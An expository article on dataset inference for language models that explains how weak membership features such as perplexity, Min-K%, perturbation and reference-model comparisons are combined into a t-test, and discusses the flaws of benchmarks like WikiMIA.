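# Dataset inference for language models: combining weak membership features into a statistical test

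## What the test is for and the terms it uses

Dataset inference is a statistical test of whether a developer used a particular collection of data to train a machine-learning model. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) adapted it to large language models, which developers train on trillions of words of text, much of it copied from the web. The researchers had in mind copyright disputes such as the lawsuit between *The New York Times* and OpenAI.

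The paper's running example is a writer who suspects that a company trained a language model on her published book without her consent. She picks, say, a hundred passages from the book. She also has drafts of the same chapters that she never published, so the model cannot have seen them. If the company did not train on her book, the printed passages and the drafts should, on average, be equally easy for the model to predict. If it did, the printed passages should be slightly easier to predict. The comparison assumes that the drafts are the same kind of writing as the book, which may not hold, since revision can change the writing.

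The printed passages are the suspect set: the texts that the provider allegedly used in training. The drafts are the held-out set: comparable texts that the provider cannot have used. (The 2024 paper calls this the validation set.)

Maini and colleagues describe three parties to the dispute, each with different access to the model. The writer has black-box access, meaning that she can send the model text and read its replies. The provider has full access, including to the training data, but also has a stake in the outcome, so an arbiter, such as a law enforcement agency, runs the test. The arbiter needs gray-box access, which provides the probabilities or losses that the model assigns to a text but not the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The test cannot run without the losses. The paper is inconsistent about them in one place, where it lists the loss under black-box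 access and then names it as what gray-box access adds.

A trusted arbiter also keeps the drafts from the provider, which could otherwise train on them and make them useless as a held-out set for any later model. Maini and colleagues concede that the arrangement needs a legal framework, because without one a provider could refuse to let anyone query the model.

### Token probabilities and loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole passage follows from the chain rule, which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, write as

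Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, each given the tokens before it. The passage's probability is the product of these, 0.01. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that number, about 4.6. To compare texts of different lengths, we divide the loss by the number of tokens, which gives about 1.15 here. A low loss means the model predicted the text well.

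Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss on the training texts. A text in the training data is a member, and any other text is a non-member. Members have lower losses on average, but the difference is small. Carlini and colleagues report that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a training loss only about 10% below its loss on unseen text, after roughly twelve passes over the data. Developers of later models typically make a single pass, which makes the difference even smaller. Loss also varies for reasons unrelated to training. Boilerplate is easy to predict even for a model that never trained on that copy of it, and a page full of invented names is hard to predict. A low loss on the writer's book is therefore not enough to show that the model trained on it, and she needs the drafts for comparison.

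### Membership inference, dataset inference and extraction

Membership inference is the attempt to decide whether a single text is a member. The simplest version calls the text a member if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. Researchers usually evaluate such a score by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member as more member-like than a randomly chosen non-member. A perfect score has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank non-members as more member-like than members.

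Using much more compute helps only to a limited extent. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled up one of the strongest known attacks, which requires training many additional models for comparison. They ran it against models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. This means that, given one random text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack ranks them in the wrong order more than three times in ten. That is too unreliable to decide a lawsuit about one paragraph.

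Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole set of texts. A weak membership signal can add up over many texts, just as ten thousand tosses can reveal that a coin lands heads 52% of the time when one toss cannot. Testing the whole set also suits the dispute, since a writer's complaint is usually about her book rather than a single paragraph.

Extraction is a different task, in which the investigator tries to make the model reproduce a training text word for word. Carlini and colleagues define a string as extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. They generated 1,800 candidate texts from GPT-2 and confirmed that more than 600 were verbatim pieces of its training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models and found that Meta's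 Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost verbatim from its first few words.

A writer who can extract her book from the model has little need for a t-test. Most writers cannot, since by Cooper and colleagues' measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. Failure to extract a book is also poor evidence that the provider left it out of the training data. Carlini and colleagues noted that training texts do not have noticeably lower losses on average than other texts, and that extraction succeeds on the worst cases, which are the texts a model has memorised. Dataset inference depends on the average difference between training texts and other texts being larger than zero, even if it is too small to notice in a single text.

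### Null hypothesis and p-value

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the data may refute. In this test, the null hypothesis is that the provider did not train on the suspect set. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Suppose the printed passages look more member-like than the drafts and the p-value is 0.01. If the provider had not trained on the book, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in a hundred such tests. The probability that the provider is innocent is not necessarily 1%, because it also depends on how plausible the accusation was before the test.

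The tester fixes a threshold in advance and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. Maini and colleagues use 0.1, which is lenient for an accusation. At that level, a single test of an innocent provider has a one-in-ten chance of producing a false positive, meaning a finding against that provider, even if the test is otherwise sound. A p-value above the threshold does not show that the provider is innocent, because the signal may have been too weak to detect.

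The p-value calculation assumes that, apart from training, only chance can produce a gap between the two sets. If the drafts differ from the book in some systematic way unrelated to training (a distribution shift), the p-value can be tiny even when the accusation is false. The method therefore requires the two sets to be IID (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each text is drawn separately, from the same source and in the same way.

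### The 2021 method for image classifiers

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) introduced the test for a different kind of dispute. A company trains an image classifier on private pictures and sells access to it. A rival copies the classifier, for instance by sending it many images and training a new model on its answers, and the company wants to prove the theft. The copy carries some information from the original training set no matter how the rival made it, and the company still has that set to test with.

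The test uses an image's distance from the classifier's decision boundary, which is the border between the regions of image space assigned to different classes. Training tends to push the training images away from this boundary, while other images, which did not influence it, tend to lie closer. The owner can estimate the distance from the predicted labels alone with a procedure called Blind Walk, which adds noise to an image in one random direction, step by step, until the label changes, and records the distance covered. A small regression model, which the owner has fitted beforehand on her own classifier, turns thirty such distances for each image into a single score. A t-test then compares the scores of private and public images, and the result is either "stolen" or "inconclusive".

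On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the test used ten private images and gave p-values of about 10⁻⁴ for copies that a thief had made by querying the original model, compared with 0.675 for an independently trained classifier. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes, the p-values for the same kinds of copy were higher, at about 0.1 with ten images.

The paper also contains the theorem that motivates testing sets instead of single items. The theorem uses a very simple setting with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has some coordinates that determine its class and D others that are pure Gaussian noise with variance σ². A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and visits each of m training examples once, adding the example multiplied by its label to the weights. Its weights on the noise coordinates therefore end up as the signed sum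 of the noise in all m examples.

Now take the margin of an example, meaning its label times the classifier's output. For a training example, its own noise is one of the terms in that sum, and multiplied by itself it contributes Dσ² on average. A fresh example lacks that term. The expected gap between members and non-members is thus Dσ², whatever the size of the training set. But the noise of all the other training examples enters the margin too, with random sign, and its variance is about mDσ⁴. As m grows the gap stays put while the scatter around it widens. The chance of deciding correctly whether one example is a member is at most

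1 − Φ(−√(D/2m)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This tends to 0.5, a coin flip, as the training set grows. With 50,000 training examples and D = 900 the formula gives about 0.538 (the paper prints 0.526).

The owner of the training set does far better because she can average the margin over all m examples. Averaging divides the variance by m, the m cancels, and her chance of a correct verdict becomes 1 − Φ(−√D/(2√2)). For D = 900, her chance of a wrong verdict is about 10⁻²⁶.

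For a writer testing a language model, the theorem can only be suggestive, because language models are not linear and prose is not Gaussian noise. Also, the training set's size, m, cancels only if the tester uses the entire training set. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) analyzed the same linear setting when the owner tests only k examples. With a threshold that balances false accusations against missed thefts, the chance of a false accusation is 1 − Φ(√(kD)/(2√(2m))). For a given D, this depends only on the fraction k/m. For D = 10, the chance is still 0.309 with 10,000 examples tested, which by their formula corresponds to a training set of 50,000. A book is a tiny fraction of a modern training corpus. The theorem explains why pooling helps, but only experiments can settle whether a few hundred passages are enough for a language model.

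Szyller and colleagues also produced a false positive in practice. They split the CIFAR-10 training images in half, gave one half to the "owner" and trained an independent classifier on the other. The test flagged this classifier as stolen, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ from ten images, although its training data included neither the owner's images nor the public images used for comparison. Fitting the regression model on more data did not remove the false positive, and neither did using a larger regression model. In both attempts, they fitted the regression model on the owner's classifier and then applied it to the suspect one. They did not try fitting it on the suspect model itself, as the language-model version does.

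Between the two versions, *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to encoders trained on unlabelled images. These encoders have no decision boundaries, so the test compares how probable their representations of training and test images are under a fitted statistical model.

### The procedure in outline

A language model also has no convenient boundary to measure. Maini and colleagues instead use a set of membership features, which are numbers computed from a text and the model that tend to differ between members and non-members. The loss is one such feature. Their experiments on the openly documented Pythia models used 52 features.

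The arbiter first checks that the suspect and held-out sets are comparable and that the held-out set has stayed private. The arbiter then divides each set into two halves, split A and split B. On split A, the arbiter computes every feature for every text, labels the suspect texts 0 and the held-out texts 1, and fits a linear regression that predicts the label from the features. The regression gives each feature a weight, which is large for features that separate the two sets and near zero for the rest.

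The arbiter runs the test on split B, computing the same features on these texts and combining them with the weights from split A. The weighted sum is the text's membership score, and a lower score means the text looks more like a member. A one-sided t-test then checks whether the mean score of the suspect texts is further below the mean score of the held-out texts than chance would readily explain. The two splits have to stay separate because a regression with 52 features will nearly always find some combination that separates the suspect texts it was fitted to from the held-out ones, even if the provider never trained on any of them. A combination that fitted only noise should separate fresh texts no better than chance.

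## The features measured on each text

Almost every membership feature is computed from the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to a text's tokens. Suppose a text has five tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.02, each given the tokens before it. Their natural logarithms are −0.693, −0.223, −2.303, −0.105 and −3.912, which add up to −7.236. Dividing by five and dropping the minus sign gives a mean loss of 1.447 per token.

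In the formulas below, x is the text, N is its number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the tokens before it. L(x) is the mean loss per token, and all logarithms are natural.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss:

P(x) = exp(L(x)), where L(x) = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ.

The perplexity of the five tokens is exp(1.447), or 4.25. A model that gave equal probability to 4.25 tokens at every step would have the same mean loss.

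Like the loss, perplexity should be lower for members. But the choice of words in a text affects its perplexity far more than membership does. If training raised all five probabilities in the example by 5%, the perplexity would fall from 4.25 to 4.05. If the text instead ended with a more predictable word, with a probability of 0.2 rather than 0.02, the perplexity would fall to 2.68.

Boilerplate and other easy texts can therefore have low perplexity, just as they can have low loss, even if the model was not trained on them. Maini and colleagues warn that perplexity produces many false positives. Machine-written prose can cause the same error. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write the held-out texts, and they observe that such texts are usually simpler than human writing and so have lower perplexity.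 The same bias affects the zlib ratio and Min-K%, both described below. Difficult texts can cause the opposite error. For example, a novel in dialect can have high perplexity even if the provider trained on it.

Loss and perplexity rank texts in the same order, so they have the same AUC. But they behave differently in a linear regression, because perplexity is the exponential of mean loss, which stretches the upper end of the scale. A rise in mean loss from 1 to 2 adds about 5 to the perplexity, while a rise from 4 to 5 adds about 94. A few very difficult texts can therefore dominate a feature that uses perplexity.

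### The ratio of perplexity to compressed size

One way to allow for easy texts is to compare the model with a cruder measure of predictability. The zlib library compresses a text by replacing repeated strings with pointers to their earlier occurrences and by giving frequent characters shorter codes. Carlini and colleagues used it for this purpose in their work on GPT-2, and Maini and colleagues define the feature as

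P(x) / zlib(x),

where zlib(x) is the size of the compressed text in bits. (They call this size the text's entropy.) Training fits the model to its members, whereas nobody has fitted zlib to them, so a member should have a low perplexity for its compressed size.

Five tokens are too few to compress, so this example uses two longer passages of equal length, each with a perplexity of 4.25. One is ordinary prose and compresses to 4,000 bits, so its ratio of perplexity to compressed size is 0.0011. The other repeats a slogan and compresses to 1,000 bits, so its ratio is 0.0043. The higher ratio makes the repetitive passage look less like a member, which is appropriate because its repetitions would make it easy for any model to predict.

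The correction works only for predictability that zlib can detect. An alphabetical list of the fifty American states contains few long repetitions, so zlib cannot shorten it much. But a language model trained on other copies of the list will predict nearly every token, so a new copy would look like a member. Standard contract clauses pose the same problem.

The ratio of perplexity to compressed size also depends on length. Perplexity is an average per token, but compressed size is a total, so a text twice as long has roughly half the ratio. If the writer's printed passages were longer than her drafts, the passages would look more member-like on this feature whether or not the provider trained on them. An arbiter can prevent this by cutting all texts to the same length.

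### Min-K% and Max-K% probability

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed leaving the easy tokens out altogether. Their feature, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log pᵢ, summed over those tokens,

where E is the number of tokens selected. With K = 40, the example text contributes two tokens, those with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.1. The average of −3.912 and −2.303 is −3.11.

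Shi and colleagues hypothesise that an unseen text is likely to contain a few outlier words with very low probabilities, and that a training text is less likely to contain them. There is some reason to focus on these words, because loss has more room to fall on low-probability tokens. Raising a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.1 lowers its loss by 1.609, while the loss on a token that already has a probability of 0.9 can fall by at most 0.105.

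In Shi and colleagues' version, a higher value suggests that the text is a member. Maini and colleagues describe the average negative log-probability instead, so a lower value suggests membership.

Shi and colleagues tried K values of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a LLaMA model, found that 20 worked best and used it in all their experiments. Later papers often use 20 as well. *Gap-K%* (2026), for example, fixes K at 20 for every method of this type. Maini and colleagues computed the feature at seven values of K from 5 to 60 and used the regression to choose among them. On short texts, a small K makes the feature depend on very few tokens. With K = 20, the value for the five-token text is −3.91, which comes entirely from the last token.

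Min-K% also has trouble with easy texts. A passage made up of common words may contain no outliers, and *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) finds that Min-K% tends to misclassify such passages as training data. Min-K% can also misclassify difficult members as non-members. The invented names in a fantasy novel have low probabilities on first appearance even if the model trained on the book, and Min-K% gives those tokens more weight than perplexity does.

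This requires slightly more access than perplexity does. The provider must return the probability of each token in the text, not just a single loss figure for the whole text, because the arbiter has to know which tokens were improbable.

Maini and colleagues include Max-K% in their list of features, but the text of their paper neither defines nor motivates it. By analogy with Min-K%, it is the average log-probability of the K% of tokens with the highest probabilities. With K = 40, the example text contributes the tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the average is −0.16. One possible rationale is that training makes already likely tokens even more likely. Their log-probabilities can increase only slightly, though, since they are already close to the maximum of zero. Most passages also contain enough punctuation, word endings and stock phrases to bring the value near zero without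 any training on the passage itself.

### Min-K%++

A probability of 0.02 can arise in very different circumstances. It may be the highest probability at that position, as when a sentence introduces a character and almost any surname could follow. Or the model may have given nearly all the probability to one other word. Min-K% treats both cases alike. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Min-K%++*, separate them by comparing each token with the alternatives at its position. For the token xₜ and the tokens before it, written x₍<t₎, the score is

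s(xₜ) = (log p(xₜ | x₍<t₎) − μₜ) / σₜ,

where

μₜ = Σᵥ p(v | x₍<t₎) log p(v | x₍<t₎)

and

σₜ = √( Σᵥ p(v | x₍<t₎) (log p(v | x₍<t₎) − μₜ)² ).

The sums run over every token v in the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the model's probability for it, so μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability at that position. Min-K%++ is the average of the lowest K% of these scores.

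The last token of the example shows the difference. If the model spreads the remaining probability of 0.98 evenly over 98 other tokens, each gets 0.01, so μ is −4.59 and σ is 0.097. The token's log-probability of −3.91 is above the mean, and its score is about +7. If a single other token has the whole 0.98, μ is −0.098, σ is 0.545 and the score is about −7. Min-K% would use −3.91 both times. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a ten-token vocabulary and a target token whose probability is 0.2 in both cases.

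Their theoretical argument concerns continuous data, such as the brightness of pixels. It relies on an earlier proof that ordinary maximum-likelihood training is closely related to another objective, implicit score matching, which for M training examples with d dimensions is

(1/M) Σₓ [ ½‖ψ(x)‖² + Σᵢ ∂ψᵢ(x)/∂xᵢ ], where ψ(x) = ∂ log p(x)/∂x.

Here ψ is the slope of the log-probability. Minimizing the squared slope pushes the slope towards zero at the training examples, and minimizing the sum of second derivatives pushes the curvature below zero. A point with zero slope and negative curvature along a dimension is a local maximum along that dimension. Training examples should therefore tend to lie on or near small peaks of the distribution.

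Zhang and colleagues checked this with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which they had trained on CIFAR-10. They changed one pixel at a time in training images and plotted the model's estimate of the likelihood, which peaked at the pixel's original value. They plotted only training images, so the plots do not show that other images lack such peaks.

Tokens have no slope or curvature, so Zhang and colleagues adapt the idea from pixels to words by analogy. They use the other tokens in the vocabulary in place of neighbouring pixel values, and assume that a training token will tend to be more probable than many of its alternatives. The division by σₜ comes instead from temperature scaling, a technique for calibrating the probabilities of neural networks. Zhang and colleagues found that both adjustments improved the feature. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) presents them as a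 remedy for Min-K%'s sensitivity to text length and its instability on short texts.

Min-K%++ would give a false positive on text that always takes the most likely continuation. If the model writes a page by choosing its most probable token at every step, each token on that page is a peak, even though the model was never trained on it. A misprint in a book can count heavily against membership, because the model may still give most of the probability to the correct spelling. The misprint then gets a strongly negative score, and Min-K%++ averages only the lowest scores.

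Min-K%++ also needs more access than any other feature here. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the tokens that occur in the text, but μₜ and σₜ depend on the full next-token distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 50,000 numbers at each position instead of one. The model already computes these numbers, so using them adds negligible computation, but a provider may not release them. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* names GPT-3 as a model for which they are unavailable. Zhang and colleagues include the full distribution in "gray-box access", while Maini and colleagues use the same term for access to losses or perplexities. An arbiter with only losses or perplexities could not compute Min-K%++.

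### Comparison with perturbed copies

If the model trained on an exact sequence of words, it may predict that sequence better than a slightly altered version. The arbiter can test this by making a perturbed copy, x̃, and computing its loss with the same model. Maini and colleagues describe five kinds of perturbation:

- changes to the white space
- synonyms in place of some words
- typing errors in individual characters
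- random deletions
- changes between capital and small letters

They made the copies with NL-Augmenter, an open library of text transformations.

Each comparison gives four features. Suppose the copy of the five-token text with a typing error has a mean loss of 1.80, and hence a perplexity of 6.05. Then

- the loss difference, L(x) − L(x̃), is −0.35
- the loss ratio, L(x) / L(x̃), is 0.80
- the perplexity difference, P(x) − P(x̃), is −1.80
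- the perplexity ratio, P(x) / P(x̃), is 0.70

On all four, a lower value suggests a member, because the perturbation has done more damage.

This approach is appealing because each text serves as its own baseline. A difficult passage remains difficult after one typing error, so comparing the two versions cancels out much of the difficulty, and the arbiter needs no second model. Carlini and colleagues had already compared texts with their lower-case versions, and in 2023 Mattern and colleagues introduced a neighbourhood comparison that swaps words for plausible alternatives. According to *Gap-K%*, that method uses a masked language model, which fills in blanks, and averages the losses of several altered copies.

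Each perturbation can mislead in a different way. Indentation is part of Python's syntax, so changing the white space raises the loss on Python code whether or not the model trained on that file. Lowercasing has no effect on a chat log without capitals. Legal formulas leave little room for synonyms, so substituting one raises the loss sharply, even in a new contract the model has never seen. Texts with rigid conventions tend to look like members, while loosely written ones do not.

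Another problem is that the provider may have trained on a scanned copy of the writer's book, with broken lines and different quotation marks. Her clean manuscript would then be a slightly perturbed version of the training text. Features that depend on white space or single characters could lose much of their signal, while those based on synonym substitution should lose less.

### DetectGPT

DetectGPT is a method for recognising machine-generated text, which Maini and colleagues treat as a special case of perturbation. A separate language model removes random spans of the text and fills the gaps with new wording. After repeating this n times, the arbiter compares the log-probability of the original with the average over the rewritten copies:

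d(x) = log p(x) − (1/n) Σⱼ log p(x̃ⱼ).

A higher value suggests that the text is a member. Averaging over several copies makes the result less dependent on one random alteration, and the rewritten copies read more naturally than text with random typing errors. But this method takes more computation, because the arbiter must run the infilling model and then query the suspect model for every copy.

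To continue the example with log-probabilities per token, suppose three rewritten copies have values of −1.60, −1.75 and −1.90, which average −1.75. The original has −1.447, so the difference, d, is 0.30. A common variant, z, divides d by the standard deviation of the copies' values, which is 0.15 here, so z = 2.0. Maini and colleagues report results for two versions labeled d and z, which are presumably these.

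DetectGPT can fail as a membership feature because it was designed to detect model-generated text. Text from a language model tends to lie at a local peak of that model's probability, so rewriting it lowers the probability. Such text would score like a member even if the provider had never trained on it. If the writer had used the suspect model to polish her chapters before publication but had left her drafts alone, the printed passages could have higher DetectGPT scores for that reason only.

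Shi and colleagues call Mattern's neighbourhood comparison identical to DetectGPT. The two methods use the same basic formula for different purposes. Maini and colleagues list them separately because they count Mattern's method as synonym substitution and use the name DetectGPT only for infilling by an external model.

### Comparison with reference models

A reference model, f′, that has never trained on the text provides an outside estimate of how difficult the text is. The arbiter can compare its loss, L′(x), with the suspect model's loss, L(x). If the reference model's mean loss on the five tokens is 1.60, the loss ratio is 1.447 / 1.60, or 0.90, and the difference is −0.15. The reference model's perplexity is then 4.95, so the perplexity ratio is 0.86 and the difference is −0.70. Lower ratios and differences suggest a member, because the suspect model predicts the text better than the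 text's general difficulty would explain.

The ideal reference would be a model with the same architecture as the suspect model, trained on similar data without the disputed texts. Shi and colleagues note that this is rarely possible for large language models, since outsiders do not know the training data and a second training run would cost too much. For one of their baselines, they instead used a smaller model from the same family, such as LLaMA-7B for LLaMA-65B or Pythia-70M for Pythia-2.8B. These smaller models had trained on the same data. The comparison can still work if the larger model memorises more, but membership then affects both losses.

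Maini and colleagues chose reference models that were unlikely to have trained on the suspect texts:

- SILO, whose developers used freely licensed text
- TinyStories-1M and TinyStories-33M, two very small models whose training stories GPT models had written
- Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model that, by Maini and colleagues' account, also trained on text from GPT models

The drawback of this independence is that the reference models differ from the suspect model in much more than their exposure to one book. A model trained only on simple stories will have a high loss on a court judgment or a chemistry paper. Any large model trained on web data will have a much lower loss, whether or not it trained on that document. Maini and colleagues' rule for a single text, which labels it a member if the suspect model's loss is below the reference model's, would therefore label nearly all such documents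 as members. Dataset inference is less affected, because it uses only the difference between the suspect and held-out sets. But if the printed book contains more technical passages than the drafts, the gap in ability between the models can again be mistaken for evidence of training.

SILO's training data consists of freely licensed works, so it may overlap with a suspect set of old books or openly licensed code. SILO and the suspect model would then both have low loss on members because both had trained on them, and comparing their losses would lose some of its power.

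Even a well-chosen reference model may divide text into tokens differently from the model being tested. Suppose both models give a passage the same probability, with a total loss of 188, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 150. Their mean losses per token are 1.45 and 1.25, a ratio of about 1.15, although neither model predicted the passage better. Dividing both total losses by the number of characters would avoid this. Maini and colleagues label all their reference-model features "normalized" but do not explain how they normalised them.

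### The feature list of the 2024 paper

Although Maini and colleagues give the number of features as 52, the appendix to their paper contains a chart of the regression weights with 56 rows:

| Type of feature | Rows in the chart | Output from the suspect model | Other tools |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1 | Loss of the text | None |
| zlib ratio | 1 | Loss of the text | zlib |
| Min-K% | 7 | Probability of each token | None |
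| Max-K% | 7 | Probability of each token | None |
| Perturbed copies | 24 | Losses of the text and of six copies | Text-alteration library |
| Reference models | 16 | Loss of the text | Four reference models |
| DetectGPT | 0 | Losses of the text and of several copies | Infilling model |
| Min-K%++ | 0 | Full next-token distribution | None |

The most likely source of the discrepancy is a sixth perturbation, the "underscore trick", which appears in the chart but not in the paper's description of the method. Judging by its name, it replaces spaces with underscores. Each perturbation has four rows in the chart, and leaving out the four for the underscore trick brings the total to 52. Maini and colleagues do not give this explanation.

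It is also unclear whether the regression used DetectGPT. According to the paper, the procedure combines all the methods it describes, including DetectGPT. But the chart of weights omits ten of the 66 rows in a separate chart of AUCs, which are the two DetectGPT features and eight averages over other features. This suggests that the regression did not use them.

Whichever count is right, the list holds far fewer than 52 independent pieces of evidence. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that many of the features overlap and differ only in using perplexity or log-likelihood, or a ratio or a difference. Some of the duplication is exact. Since perplexity is the exponential of the loss,

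log(P(x) / P(x̃)) = L(x) − L(x̃).

The perplexity ratio and the loss difference thus contain the same information on different scales. Maini and colleagues' results support this. They computed AUCs on 20 parts of the Pile, the public text collection on which the Pythia models were trained. For each of the six perturbations, the two features' AUCs add up to 1 on every part, apart from rounding. The two features rank the texts identically once the sign of one is reversed, so the 24 perturbation features give at most 18 different rankings.

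The Min-K% and Max-K% features overlap in another way. The lowest 60% and the highest 40% of a text's tokens together make up the whole text, so in the example

0.6 × (−2.303) + 0.4 × (−0.164) = −1.447,

which is the mean loss with a minus sign. Min-50% with Max-50%, and Min-40% with Max-60%, give the same total. The mean loss has no row of its own in the chart, but the regression can reconstruct it in three ways. With features that overlap like this, the regression can shift weight from one to another and leave the membership score almost unchanged, so the weight on any single feature is hard to interpret.

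Most of the computation needed to measure these features goes to the extra queries. If the arbiter makes one copy of each text for each of the six perturbations, the suspect model processes every text seven times, and each of the four reference models processes it once. Maini and colleagues used up to four machines at a time, with graphics cards that had 48 GB of memory.

Zhang and colleagues posted the Min-K%++ paper in April 2024, before the first version of the dataset-inference paper appeared in June. A later implementation could add Min-K%++ where the provider releases the full distribution, but published accounts do not always make clear whether one did. Zhao and colleagues, who extended dataset inference in 2025, discuss Min-K%++ among the known membership signals. Their examples of the standard features of dataset inference are perplexity and Min-K% probabilities, however, so the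 discussion alone does not show that their test used Min-K%++. In research on single texts, Min-K%++ has become a common baseline. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), for example, uses it alongside perplexity, the zlib ratio, lower-casing, a reference model and Min-K%.

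## Why a single feature fails to identify training texts

If one feature could reliably distinguish members from non-members, the arbiter would need neither a regression nor a t-test. Min-K%, introduced by Shi and colleagues, seemed to come close, with an AUC of about 0.7 on WikiMIA, a benchmark they built from Wikipedia articles. Later work showed that the articles' dates could account for a score that high.

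### WikiMIA and the reversal experiment

A benchmark for membership inference needs texts that are known to be in or out of a model's training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so Shi and colleagues used dates to build WikiMIA. According to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), WikiMIA treats articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 1 January 2023 as non-members. A model that finished training before 2023 cannot have been trained on the later articles. But those articles also cover newer events and use newer terms, which alone makes them harder for a model trained on older text to predict.

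Maini and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the non-members, using the Pythia models. On WikiMIA, Min-K% had an AUC close to 0.7. They then used Wikipedia text from the Pile, which comes with separate training and validation splits from the same period. There the AUC fell to about 0.5. (Their full chart of features gives 0.59 on Wikipedia when K is 10, so "about 0.5" does not describe every setting.)

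A reversal experiment replaced the older articles in WikiMIA with Wikipedia texts from the Pile's validation split and kept the articles from after 2023. The Pythia models had trained on neither group, so a feature that measured membership would have had an AUC of 0.5. Min-K% again reached about 0.7 because it scored the older texts as likelier members simply for being older. A score of 0.7 on WikiMIA is therefore no evidence that Min-K% detects membership, though the experiment does not prove that it can't.

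In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) left the members alone and changed only the non-members. Their members were Wikipedia texts from the Pile, which date from before March 2020. The non-members came first from the Pile's test split and then from articles that Wikipedia's editors had created since August 2023. These are the AUCs for the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters:

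| Feature | Non-members from the same period | Non-members from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| zlib ratio | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Perturbed copies | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

Every feature improves, although the model has learned nothing more about the members. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the exact settings of the earlier papers, so they do not attribute all of the earlier success to the dates. Wang and colleagues point out that a simple classifier that looks only at the words of a text, and never queries the model, also does better on WikiMIA than the best published feature.

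### AUCs on different parts of the Pile

Maini and colleagues found that no single feature works on all 20 parts of the Pile, even with matched dates. The six parts below include the most extreme results for these six features. PhilPapers contains philosophy papers, and the Ubuntu part contains chat logs.

| Feature | PhilPapers | PubMed Abstracts | StackExchange | Ubuntu | Wikipedia | GitHub |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
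| Perplexity | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| zlib ratio | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Min-10% | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Max-10% | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Synonym substitution (perplexity ratio) | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| TinyStories-1M as reference (perplexity ratio) | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

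Across all 20 parts, 91 of the 120 AUCs for these features lie between 0.45 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Synonym substitution has the highest AUC on PhilPapers, at 0.70, and the lowest on PubMed Abstracts, at 0.32. If an arbiter chose it for its success on philosophy papers and applied the same rule to pairs of medical abstracts, each with one member and one non-member, the rule would pick the non-member as the likelier training text 68% of the time. Perplexity has the same problem, with an AUC of 0.63 on StackExchange and 0.30 on Ubuntu.

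AUCs this far below 0.5 are strange, because training should not make members harder to predict than non-members. Part of the explanation is that the chart scores some features in opposite directions. Perplexity and Min-60% should rank texts in a similar order, yet their AUCs are 0.63 and 0.36 on StackExchange, and 0.30 and 0.70 on Ubuntu. But perplexity's own AUC is above 0.5 on StackExchange and below 0.5 on Ubuntu, so members must have higher perplexity than non-members on one of the two, whichever direction the chart uses. Training cannot explain that, so the cause must be chance or some other difference between the training and validation texts.

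Chance may well explain some of the variation in a single feature's performance. Maini and colleagues found that the AUC of Min-K% ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across different random subsets of the Pile's training and validation data. With 1,000 independent texts on each side, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.013, so chance would almost never produce such a range. With 25 on each side, the standard error is about 0.08, and the range would be much less surprising. They do not give the size of the subsets in their account of the experiment.

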